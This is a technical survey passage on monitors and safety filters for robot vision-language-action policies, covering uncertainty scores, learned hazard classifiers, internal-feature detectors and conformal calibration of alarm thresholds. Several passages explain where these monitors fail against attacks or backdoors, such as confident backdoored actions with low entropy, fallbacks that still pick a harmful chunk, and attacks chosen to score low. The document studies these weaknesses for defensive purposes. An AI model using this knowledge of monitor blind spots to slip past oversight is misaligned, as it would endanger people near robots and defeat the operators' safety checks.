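Gupta also ran the same number of episodes with SafeContract clipping the commands. Task success fell from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT, from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these drops was statistically significant, but 50 episodes are too few to rule out a real drop for ACT.

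These AUROCs describe whole episodes, so they don't show how early an alarm would come. Gupta also didn't test any attacks. An attack that makes the arm tremble would probably raise the reversal rate, but one that moves it smoothly to the wrong object might not. Gupta points out that no monitor that uses only actions can detect a valid movement toward a wrong target, because the right target depends on the scene and the instruction.

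### Uncertainty in the policy's tokens

A token policy that spreads its probability evenly over many tokens is probably unsure of its next movement. The usual measure is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 8 bits when 256 tokens are equally likely.

Entropy does not depend on how far apart the possible movements are. In the earlier OpenVLA example, each bin is 0.39 mm wide. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over four neighbouring bins, the entropy is 2 bits, even though the four movements differ by little more than a millimetre. The entropy is only 0.47 bits when the policy gives 90% to the first bin and 10% to the last, and those two movements are almost 10 cm apart and in opposite directions.

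Token uncertainty has been a weak predictor of failure. *SAFE* (2025) compared four versions of it on long tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated robot benchmark. The AUROC was 0.44 to 0.54 for OpenVLA, which is close to guessing, and 0.47 to 0.69 for π0-FAST.

How a filter combines uncertainty over time may explain part of this. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) argues that averaging hides short spikes near the start of a failure. If the entropy is 0.5 bits for 195 steps and 6 bits for five, the average is only 0.64 bits. But taking the maximum is not enough by itself, since the highest token entropy in an episode detected OpenVLA's failures no better than guessing in the SAFE tests.

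Further training can make the probabilities more informative. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) trained OpenVLA on successful and failed runs so that its confidence would be higher in the successful ones. On held-out runs, the AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.73, while task success fell from 58% to 55%. After this training, confidence is a learned failure score and, like any other, depends on its training examples.

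A confident policy can be wrong because its probabilities reflect which action fits the input according to its training, not what will happen if the robot carries that action out. If a manipulated picture makes a policy mistake a knife for a spoon, the policy may move toward the knife with high confidence. A backdoor can make the policy even more confident. Training a token policy raises the probability of the demonstrated actions, including those in poisoned demonstrations, so a well-learned backdoor can produce its harmful action with very low entropy.

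### Disagreement among sampled movements

A filter can also sample several action chunks from the policy for the same image and measure how much they differ in physical units. This works for flow-matching policies, which have no token probabilities.

Variance, the obvious measure, does not distinguish uncertainty from a choice between good options. Suppose a policy can pass an obstacle on either side, and five of ten samples go 5 cm left and five go 5 cm right. The variance is 25 cm². If the ten samples are instead spread evenly from 4.5 cm left to 4.5 cm right, the variance is only 8.25 cm², although several would hit the obstacle.

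Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, address this with action-chunk entropy. They sort the sampled positions into bins, compute the entropy for each future moment and sum it over the chunk. With 1 cm bins, the two tight groups in the example have an entropy of 1 bit and the even spread has 3.3 bits, so the score ranks the two cases correctly.

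Disagreement can also appear between one plan and the next. If a policy predicts 16 movements and carries out eight, the remaining eight cover the same moments as the first half of the next chunk. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this overlap in a score called STAC. STAC samples many chunks at each replanning step, measures the statistical distance Dᵢ between the old and new distributions over the shared moments, and adds up the distances:

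score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ.

The score grows quickly when the robot keeps changing its plan, but grows little when the robot sticks to one, even a bad one. In a simulated task in which two robots had to close a box of unfamiliar size, STAC detected 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 7%. When Agia and colleagues chose conditions that mostly made the robots drift, stall or pursue a wrong plan steadily, it detected only 44%.

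Adding up distances also gives longer episodes higher scores. Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores flagged failed runs mainly because those runs lasted longer, which delays the alarm. They therefore add up scores only over a short recent window.

In the SAFE tests, drawing ten chunks instead of one also slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by 2.2. With ten samples, STAC had an AUROC of 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones for π0-FAST, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for π0. The original method used 256 samples, so the smaller number may partly explain the poor result for π0. STAC does not apply to the standard OpenVLA, which predicts one movement at a time, so its predictions do not overlap.

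### Pairing two signals

Each score misses some failures, so researchers have combined them. Agia and colleagues' complete system, Sentinel, runs STAC alongside a vision-language model that checks from video whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either one does. On the steady failures that STAC often missed, the combination increased detection from 44% to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7%. On a physical robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

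The version that used GPT-4o as its vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to get an answer from it. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a robot that fails to make progress, but doesn't move erratically, rarely needs to be stopped at once. However, an attacker could make a robot move smoothly toward a person, and 14 seconds would then be far too long.

FIPER, a system by Römer and colleagues, requires two signals before it raises an alarm. The first is action-chunk entropy, and the second is how unfamiliar the camera image is, measured with random network distillation. In this method, the policy's image encoder processes images from successful runs, and engineers train one neural network to copy the outputs that another network, with fixed random weights, produces from the encoded images. The trained network makes larger copying errors on unfamiliar inputs, so the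 error serves as an unfamiliarity score.

The combination reduces false alarms, because a policy can often cope with a new scene and can hesitate briefly in a familiar one. The table shows results averaged over five tasks, three simulated and two on physical robots. It covers two types of threshold, a sensitive one that varies over the episode and a constant one.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
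|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Varying | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either score is high | Varying | 100% | 95% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% |

Even the best combination stopped about a third of successful runs at the sensitive threshold. Römer and colleagues tested small single-task policies, so the numbers may differ for a VLA. Requiring both signals also helps an attacker, who needs to keep only one low. A backdoor that produces a confident movement could pass the filter no matter how strange the image is.

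### Classifiers that judge a proposed chunk

A classifier that examines the chunk together with the scene and the instruction can distinguish between movements that look equally smooth. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one to judge chunks of five movements. A frozen multimodal model processes the instruction, the camera image, the robot's joint state and the proposed chunk. Pre-VLA averages the resulting vectors separately for each kind of input, joins the four averages, and passes them to two small networks. One outputs the probability that the chunk is valid, and the other estimates how much the chunk helps.

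Its labels come from a critic, a network that learned during reinforcement learning to estimate future reward. For each recorded chunk, Sun and colleagues computed

advantage = reward during the chunk + γ⁵ · V(after) − V(before),

where V is the critic's estimate and γ is 0.99. If V falls from 0.6 to 0.5 without any reward, the advantage is about −0.12. If the chunk causes a collision or drops an object, they set the middle term to zero, and the advantage becomes −0.6. They also penalised chunks that ended up to 20 steps before a catastrophic failure, since a bad grasp may take a while to cause a drop. After standardising the values for each task, they labelled chunks below −0.21 as invalid.

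On a separate test set, Pre-VLA let 2% of invalid chunks through and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. When it rejects a chunk, the policy generates another, up to a limit of five. Over 40,000 simulated episodes, this raised the average task success of a policy called RynnVLA-002 from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing randomly among extra chunks brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from how Pre-VLA selected chunks. Checking took about 184 milliseconds per chunk, and together with the extra sampling it raised the average time per step from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds.

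Two of Pre-VLA's design choices would matter under attack. It does not check the first 20 steps, and if it rejects every candidate chunk, the robot carries out the one with the highest estimated advantage. This fallback keeps the robot working when the policy produces an occasional bad chunk. If an attack made all five chunks harmful, Pre-VLA would select one of them.

Pre-VLA's labels also concern progress on the task more than physical danger. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead labelled chunks by the physical events they caused. Its risk classifier, Safe-Guard, works with a policy that can predict future camera images as well as actions. Before the robot moves, the policy predicts the result of the proposed chunk. Safe-Guard receives this prediction, the current images, the robot's state and all 16 commands in the chunk.

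A small transformer then computes a risk for each command and one for the chunk as a whole. The final score is the highest of these:

chunk risk = max(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₆, r_whole).

Suppose 15 commands each have a risk of 0.05 and one has a risk of 0.8. Their average is below 0.1, which could hide the dangerous command, whereas the maximum is 0.8. The score for the whole chunk covers hazards that can't be seen in any single command, such as an object slipping gradually from the gripper. However, taking the maximum means that one mistakenly high score is enough to reject a safe chunk.

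Shan and colleagues created training examples by altering expert movements, carrying them out and recording what happened. They labelled a chunk hazardous if it caused an unintended contact, dropped an object, broke a motion limit or, for example, touched a hand with a knife. They did not label a chunk hazardous just because it failed the task. The dataset has 25,434 examples, of which 7,392 are hazardous.

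On new scenes from familiar tasks, Safe-Guard detected 567 of 613 hazardous chunks and rejected 60 of 739 safe ones. When it rejected a chunk, the robot backed away by a limited amount and planned again. In 400 simulated trials, this reduced the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. The researchers added 258 local examples for tests on a physical arm, where hazardous events occurred in 43 of 60 staged runs without Safe-Guard and in 6 of 60 with it.

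Predicting a chunk's outcome and scoring it takes only 32 milliseconds. But Safe-Guard depends on the policy's own prediction, and replacing that prediction with one from another example reduced Safe-Guard's accuracy by 11 percentage points. An attack that corrupts both the prediction and the action could therefore weaken the check.

### Detectors that use the policy's internal features

SAFE trains a small detector on the large vectors that the last layer of a VLA computes before the VLA outputs an action. The idea is that failures on different tasks leave similar patterns in these vectors. The detector learns from many runs of each policy, each labelled as a success or a failure, to give high scores to failed runs. It adds less than a millisecond at run time.

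One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores, while the other uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps. Both were trained on some tasks and tested on new runs of those tasks ("seen") and on tasks left out of training ("unseen"). The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure. SimplerEnv is another set of simulated robot tasks.

| Policy and tasks | LSTM, seen | LSTM, unseen | Summed, seen | Summed, unseen |
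|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The average drop on unseen tasks is 3 to 5 points, so some of what the detectors learn carries over. But much of that information is available without training a network. Comparing each vector with the nearest ones from successful and failed runs gave an average AUROC of 0.81 on seen tasks and 0.74 on unseen ones. The tests kept the policy and simulator the same, so they measure transfer to new tasks, not to manipulated images or altered policies.

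Labelling whole runs also means that if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one. A second training term pushes scores up after the sharpest rise and down before it. The detector learns roughly where failures begin without anyone marking the moment, and its accuracy was up to 11.7% better than that of the strongest earlier classifier.

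Recordings of failed runs may also show too little of the failure itself. A detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) separated successes from failures perfectly on one set of simulated tasks. For π0.5 on a physical robot, its AUROC was 0.84 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.00). The robot data contained at most 14 failures per task, but simulated training sets of the same size still gave good results for OpenVLA. The paper attributes the difference to the robot operators, who ended failed runs early to avoid damage. Only 9% to 14% of the recorded frames in those runs came after the failure had begun.

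Reading internal features requires access to the policy's network, which a company that rents out its policy through a remote server may not provide. If the policy has a backdoor, those features come from the compromised network.

### Training on harm or only on normal behaviour

STAC, FIPER and SafeContract's limits use only normal runs, while Pre-VLA, Safe-Guard and SAFE also learn from bad ones. SAFE learns its score from both kinds but sets its threshold from successes alone. According to *FailBench* (2026), most detectors that use the policy's signals are calibrated only on successful runs. Failures are expensive to collect on a physical robot, and nobody can collect every kind.

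The two approaches estimate different quantities. A filter trained only on normal behaviour asks how rare an input x is among normal cases, with a score such as −log p(x | normal). A filter trained on harm estimates

P(harm | x) = q · p(x | harm) / [q · p(x | harm) + (1 − q) · p(x | normal)],

where q is the share of harmful cases in its training data. Where x resembles the recorded harms, the second filter has direct evidence of danger. Where x resembles nothing in either group, both probabilities on the right are close to zero, and the data hardly determine the result. The classifier still outputs a number, which may be low.

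A normal-only filter should detect such an unfamiliar case, but it cannot determine whether the case is harmful. Agia and colleagues tested detectors that measured how much an image differed from those in normal runs. When the box was an unfamiliar size, these detectors raised an alarm in every episode, including those in which the robots closed the box successfully. Normal-only filters can also miss harm caused by ordinary movements, such as opening the gripper above someone's hand.

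Shan and colleagues compared the approaches on the same data. A normal-only score based on random network distillation, which used both the images and the proposed action, detected 39% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 11%. Safe-Guard detected 92.5% with a false-alarm rate of 8%, so learning from examples of harm is a clear advantage for hazards like those in its training data. On four new tasks, balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of safe chunks accepted, fell from 92% to 76% for Safe-Guard and from 64% to 57% for the normal-only score.

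Filters have more trouble detecting new kinds of harm. When Shan and colleagues left one type of hazard out of training and then tested on it, Safe-Guard detected 61% on average, ranging from 78% for collisions with the table to 44% for gradual slips. Training on other kinds of contact seems to help a classifier recognise a new one, but training on early drops seems to help less with gradual slips, which look quite different.

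A general-purpose model with broad knowledge could in principle fill such gaps. The researchers gave GPT-6-Astra imagined images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and three examples. On a sample from four new tasks, it detected 43 of 57 hazards and flagged 27% of safe chunks, while Safe-Guard detected 36 hazards and flagged 9% of safe chunks. The general-purpose models tested this way typically needed 21 to 48 seconds per answer, too slow to check each chunk of actions while a robot is moving.

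### Why a failure detector is not an attack detector

Most of these scores predict whether the robot will complete its task. An attack detector has to determine whether someone has interfered with the robot, and a hazard detector whether the next movement will cause harm. Task failures, attacks and harm often occur without one another. A robot may miss a cup because the lighting is poor. Under attack, it may put the cup in the right place after swinging its arm through the space where a person is standing, and a detector trained on task outcomes would classify that run as a success.

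*TMT* (2026), which presents a backdoor detector for VLAs, makes the distinction in its training data. It counts a run as benign if no trigger is present, whether or not the robot completes the task, so the detector has to treat clumsy but untampered behaviour as normal. The paper also notes that each action in a malicious sequence can be plausible, and that the sequence may differ from a benign one only in the goal it serves.

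Frequent ordinary failures also make it harder to identify an attack from a detector's alarms. OpenVLA completed 51% of its tasks in Park, Li and colleagues' tests. If a robot with a similar record performed 1,000 runs and an attacker interfered with one of them, a detector that catches 80% of failures would raise about 390 alarms for ordinary mistakes and at most one for the attack. Stopping the robot may be the right response in every case, but the operator could learn almost nothing from an alarm about whether an attack had taken place.

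Some monitors estimate the goal of a policy's actions. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a small network, trained only on successful runs, that predicts the intended grasp target from the policy's internal features. If the instruction asks for a spoon and the predicted target is a knife, the system can run a check that uses more compute, even if the policy's confidence is high and the motion is smooth. This could catch an attack that changes the target, but it would not catch one that makes the robot grasp the correct object too hard.

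## Setting the alarm threshold and what the guarantee promises

Engineers can pick a filter's threshold by hand, but a limit that looks sensible may be a poor choice. Gupta found that a common speed limit would clip a significant share of the movements in expert demonstrations. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold from recorded cases. It bounds an error rate for any score, even a poor one, as long as the new case resembles the recorded ones in a precise sense.

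### Every rank is equally likely

Split conformal prediction needs two separate sets of data. Engineers fit the scoring function on a training set and freeze it. They then score n other cases, the calibration set, and derive the threshold from those n scores. They can't reuse the training set for this step because a network usually gives lower scores to runs it was trained on than to new ones.

Suppose the calibration cases are normal runs. The method assumes that these runs and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition.

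With three calibration scores and one new score, each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one comes out on top a quarter of the time. In general, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower, so

P(new score ≤ k-th smallest calibration score) = k / (n + 1).

This holds exactly when no two scores are equal, and ties can only raise the probability, as Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, engineers need k / (n + 1) to be at least 1 − α. The smallest whole number that achieves this is

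k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 normal runs and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new normal run exceeds it only if its score holds one of the ranks from 96 to 100, which has a probability of 5%.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, taking 95% of them would set the threshold at the 19th smallest score, and a new run would exceed it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The formula instead gives k = 20, which sets the threshold at the highest score and lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector based on the objects in a scene, leaves out this correction and therefore treats its error level as approximate. With 18 runs, the formula gives k = 19, which is more than the number of scores. The threshold is then infinite, so the filter meets its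 false-alarm bound only because it never intervenes.

Gupta's SafeContract toolkit fits limits for joint commands to 80% of the demonstrations and calibrates them on the other 20%. At α = 0.05, 97.9% of held-out commands stayed within the limits, which were 25% tighter than the common four-standard-deviation limits.

### A bound on false alarms is not a bound on misses

This derivation doesn't involve harmful cases, so it cannot limit how many of them get through. Suppose a filter gives every case a random score between 0 and 1. Calibration on normal runs puts the threshold near 0.95, and the filter stops 5% of normal runs, as guaranteed, but it also lets through 95% of harmful ones. A filter that scored harmful cases lower than normal ones could miss every harmful case and still meet the same bound.

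Most published detectors for robot policies bound false alarms but not misses. This is true of all four detectors, including SAFE and STAC, that Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*.

### Calibrating on harmful cases

Bounding the miss rate takes a calibration set of harmful cases. This is class-conditional conformal prediction, which applies the ranking argument within one class of cases. Suppose engineers have n harmful action chunks with risk scores, and the filter passes any chunk that scores below a threshold ε. If a new harmful chunk is exchangeable with the recorded ones, it scores below the j-th smallest of them with probability j / (n + 1). The filter can therefore use

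j = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

rounded down, and set ε to the j-th smallest harmful score. It then accepts a new harmful chunk with probability α at most.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this on a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle is either empty or filled with rice, and more than five spilled grains count as a failure. The policy, which the researchers trained to spill, proposes chunks of 16 movements. Before the arm moves, a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, simulates the chunk. A classifier estimates the probability of a spill at each predicted moment, and the highest of these is the chunk's risk score. If the score is below the threshold, the arm carries out the first eight movements and the policy plans again. Otherwise, a fallback takes over, such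 as holding the arm still.

Kim and colleagues built one world model that used only a camera and another that also used a touch sensor on the gripper. The camera can show a spill once it has begun, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a probability below 0.2 to more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. The model with touch did this for only one chunk.

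These 50 spills became the calibration set. With α = 0.12, j is 0.12 × 51 rounded down, or 6, so the threshold was the sixth lowest of the 50 risk scores. It was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model. The researchers then ran 50 new trials for each combination of bottle and model. The table shows how often the arm poured.

| Bottle | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
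| Full (harmful) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Both miss rates are close to the 12% target, and chance could easily explain the difference in 50 trials. Conformal calibration keeps the miss rate near the target even for a model that predicts spills poorly, but the false alarm rate depends on the quality of the score. The model without touch predicted spills much worse and stopped 82% of harmless pours, compared with 40% for the model with touch.

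*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) uses the same construction to decide whether to reword a VLA's instruction while the robot works. Rewording helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so the threshold is calibrated on cases in which it lowered task success, with α = 0.10. In simulation, calibration reduced the share of harmful cases in which the system still reworded the instruction from 38.9% to 9.3%. Among cases where rewording helped, the share in which the system reworded fell only from 70.2% to 67.8%. The bound applies only to changes of scene and wording like those in the calibration set.

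### How many harmful examples it takes

The threshold has to be at least the lowest harmful score, so j cannot be less than 1. This requires α(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For a 5% miss rate, the number of harmful examples, n, must be at least 19. With 19, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and a new harmful case falls below it with probability 1/20. With 18, the probability would be 1/19, or about 5.3%, which is above the 5% limit. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 examples, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

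With fewer examples, a filter can meet the bound only by stopping some cases regardless of their scores. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) proved that if a filter uses only the ranking of the scores, the lowest false-alarm rate it can achieve is 1 − (n + 1)α, where n is the number of harmful examples and α is the target. With nine harmful examples and a 5% target, it would have to stop at least half of harmless cases.

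Nineteen examples can also be too few for a useful filter, since a single case determines the threshold. If one of the 19 has a very low risk score, the filter will block almost everything. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting about 50% more examples, or roughly 30 for a 5% miss rate. In their tests on driving data and robotic grasping, a small margin like this was enough to keep false alarms low.

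Feldman and colleagues make harmful examples easier to collect by having a person watch a robot, possibly in simulation, and stop each run as soon as it looks unsafe. Their score is the distance from the robot's current state to the nearest state at which the person stopped a run. They prove that the same examples can supply both the score and the threshold, so none have to be held back for calibration. The method is meant for cases with about 25 unsafe examples rather than hundreds.

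### An average over all cases

A 5% bound on an error rate applies to the average over all cases, so the rate for some kinds of cases can be much higher. Suppose a kitchen robot spends 80% of its runs wiping tables and 20% pouring drinks. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% for wiping and 21% for pouring has an overall rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. It meets the bound but interrupts about one in five pouring runs. Misses can also be concentrated in one kind of case. If 5% of the harmful examples involve knives, a filter with a 5% miss rate could miss all of them.

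Engineers can set a separate threshold for each task or type of harm, using only the calibration cases from that group. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that the bound then holds within every group. But each group needs enough examples. Bounding the miss rate at 5% for each of ten types of harm takes at least 190 harmful examples, 19 of each type.

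This approach cannot extend to every individual scene. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so no scene has calibration cases of its own. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees coverage for every input, without assumptions about the data, is no more informative than a random choice that ignores the data. An action filter that guaranteed a false-alarm rate of 5% in every scene would therefore have to pass every action, including harmful ones, at least 95% of the time in any scene.

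The bound also doesn't guarantee that errors are independent. A filter that misses 5% of harmful cases might miss them at scattered times, or it might miss many in a row because they share a cause. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but could matter a great deal to a company with a large fleet. In the driving data they examined, misses were not strongly correlated.

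### Errors per step and errors per episode

If a filter has a false-alarm rate of 5% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing a 200-step episode without an alarm is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The filter would interrupt almost every episode, ten times on average. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% per episode would require about 0.026% per step, and certifying that would take roughly 3,900 independent calibration steps.

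But recorded steps are not independent. Each action changes the next image, and if something unusual raises the score at one step, the score will probably stay high at the next. The ranking argument therefore fails when all steps from all episodes are pooled into one calibration set, no matter how many steps there are.

The usual solution is to treat a whole episode as one case and give it a single score, the highest of its steps:

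M = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T).

With 99 normal episodes and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest M. A new normal episode triggers no alarm exactly when its M is at or below that threshold, which happens with a probability of at least 95%. The steps within an episode may depend on one another in any way, and episodes may differ in length. The filter can intervene at the first step that crosses the threshold, without waiting for the episode to end.

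Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, tested this on simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. Their method produces a set of candidate actions at each step and guarantees that, for a target share of routes, the set contains the correct action at every step. They randomly split the episodes into calibration and test sets 300 times. The average share of routes with complete coverage was never more than 0.17 percentage points from the target.

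Covering whole episodes makes the method more cautious, since one difficult step determines an episode's score. When Feliren and colleagues tested a policy called DUET in new buildings with a target of 90%, the sets averaged 6.7 actions, compared with 2.6 when they calibrated on pooled steps. Similarly, if an action filter's risk score normally jumps whenever the gripper closes on an object, the threshold has to be above that jump, which makes the filter less sensitive during the rest of the episode.

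A threshold that changes over time can reduce this loss. Park and colleagues, whose detector *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes, divide the successful calibration runs into two parts. From 30% of the runs they compute μ_t, the average score at each step t. For each of the remaining runs, they find the largest amount by which the score exceeds that average, after adjusting for how much scores usually vary. Without the adjustment, the threshold is

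threshold at step t = μ_t + q,

where q is the conformal threshold for these largest deviations. Each run still contributes only one number, so the false-alarm bound applies to the whole episode. The filter now tolerates a high score at the moment of grasping and can react to the same score while the arm is moving through free space. This works best when episodes follow a similar schedule, because a robot that grasps later than usual will have its jump at a step where the average is low.

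### An average over calibration sets

The 5% in the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but they collect only one. If its 99 runs happen to be unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low, and the filter will raise too many false alarms for as long as it uses that threshold.

If the cases are independent draws and the scores are continuous, the false-alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. With n = 99 and k = 95, its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. The actual rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and about a 10% chance of being above 8%.

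Engineers who want to be at least 90% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5% need a higher threshold. With 99 runs, they would use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2% but makes it easier for harmful cases to pass.

The same issue affects the minimum of 19 harmful examples, which keeps the miss rate to 5% only on average. If the threshold is the lowest of 19 independent harmful scores, the true miss rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, and exceeds 10% with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 14%. A buyer who will receive one particular filter therefore has reason to ask for more examples. Engineers would need 45 to be 90% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 5%, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just below 0.1.

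Podolinsky and colleagues trained a failure detector on a VLA's internal features and calibrated it in 14 runs with different selections of tasks. With standard conformal calibration, the false-alarm rate on familiar tasks met its target in only 57% to 71% of runs. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the rate only on average over calibration sets, so the rate will often be too high for an individual set.

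They then used Learn-then-Test, which can bound both error rates at once. For each candidate threshold, it tests whether the calibration data rule out both a false-alarm rate that is too high and a detection rate that is too low. Only alarms raised by the time of the failure count as detections. The thresholds that pass meet both requirements with an overall confidence of 90%, and the researchers chose the one that detects the most failures in time. If no threshold passes, the detector cannot meet the requirements with the available data.

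This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, for most of the error rates tested. In all the other runs, both bounds held on familiar tasks. The comparison somewhat favours Learn-then-Test, since it could return no threshold in the difficult runs, while the standard method had to set one in every run. But returning no threshold is useful in itself, because a threshold that comes with no warning may give engineers false confidence.

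Bounding both rates also makes it possible to estimate how often an alarm is correct. If a share π of all runs fail, the detection rate is at least β and the false-alarm rate is at most α, then

share of alarms that are correct ≥ πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α].

With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, at least 80% of alarms are correct if half of all runs fail, but that bound falls to 17% if one run in 20 fails. So engineers also need a reliable estimate of the failure rate, which they may have for clumsy grasps but are unlikely to have for attacks.

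### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

Some disturbances make many steps slightly unusual without making any of them extreme. A threshold on the highest score can miss these disturbances, but SafeContract's cumulative sum (CUSUM) test can detect them.

The test first converts each score into a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual the score is compared with the n calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

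If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high, p is 0.03. The test then updates a running total S, which starts at zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + 1[p_t < α] − α).

The term 1[p_t < α] equals 1 if the p-value is below α and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05, an unusual step adds 0.95 to the total S and an ordinary one subtracts 0.05. The filter raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h, which is 2.5 in the following run.

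| Step | p-value | Change | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | +0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.02 | +0.95 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 0.04 | +0.95 | 2.75 (alarm) |

No single step here is very unusual, but it is very unusual to see three such steps out of six. After one isolated unusual step, 19 ordinary steps bring the total back to zero, which doesn't happen with a plain sum of scores such as STAC's.

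The alarm triggers sooner when unusual steps are more frequent. If a disturbance makes 30% of steps unusual, S rises by an average of 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 per step and passes 2.5 after about ten steps. If it makes only 10% unusual, S rises by an average of 0.05 per step and takes about 50 steps. A single violent movement adds at most 0.95, so it can't trigger this alarm by itself. CUSUM therefore has to run alongside a threshold for individual chunks.

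In normal operation, up to 5% of steps have a p-value below 0.05, so the additions to S and subtractions from it nearly cancel out. S therefore tends not to fall much after a few unlucky steps, and it can pass the threshold h by chance in a long episode. Subtracting 0.10 per step instead of 0.05 would reduce this risk but slow down detection. Formulas for the false-alarm rate of CUSUM usually assume that steps are independent, which a robot's steps are not. Engineers can avoid that assumption by running the test on 99 further normal episodes, recording the highest S in each, and setting h to the 95th smallest of these values. The 5% bound then applies to whole episodes, as it does for any other score.

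## Why the guarantee does not carry over to a new attack

Conformal prediction bounds a filter's miss rate only if the new harmful case is exchangeable with the harmful cases in the calibration set, which makes its risk score equally likely to hold any rank among theirs. But an attacker chooses the new case and has good reason to pick one with a low risk score, so cases from a new attack may rank lowest every time.

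*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) measured how an attack affects such a guarantee. An image classifier returned a set of labels for each photograph, with a threshold meant to include the correct label 90% of the time. The sets met this target on ordinary photographs, but they included the correct label only about 30% of the time when an attack changed the photographs too slightly for people to notice.

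Ordinary changes can also break the guarantee. Feliren and colleagues' navigation method had lower coverage on test routes in buildings absent from the calibration data.

### How much the bound weakens

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Let d be this distance between the harmful cases behind the calibration set and those that a new attack produces. "The filter lets the case through" is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most d:

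miss rate under the new attack ≤ α + d.

With α = 0.05 and d = 0.6, the filter may miss up to 65% of attacks. Suppose 40% of the new attack's chunks resemble the calibration cases, and the other 60% are of a kind that is absent from calibration and always gets a low risk score. Then d is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.4 × 5% + 60% = 62%, close to the maximum.

A new attack can also be easier to catch than the old ones. If it makes the arm jerk violently, its risk scores may be higher than those in the calibration set, and the miss rate may fall below 5%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a change in the data will raise or lower the error rate.

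Because d is added to α, it can raise the miss rate by a larger factor when the target is strict. A filter with a target of 0.1% may miss 5.1% of attacks when d is only 0.05, which is 51 times the target.

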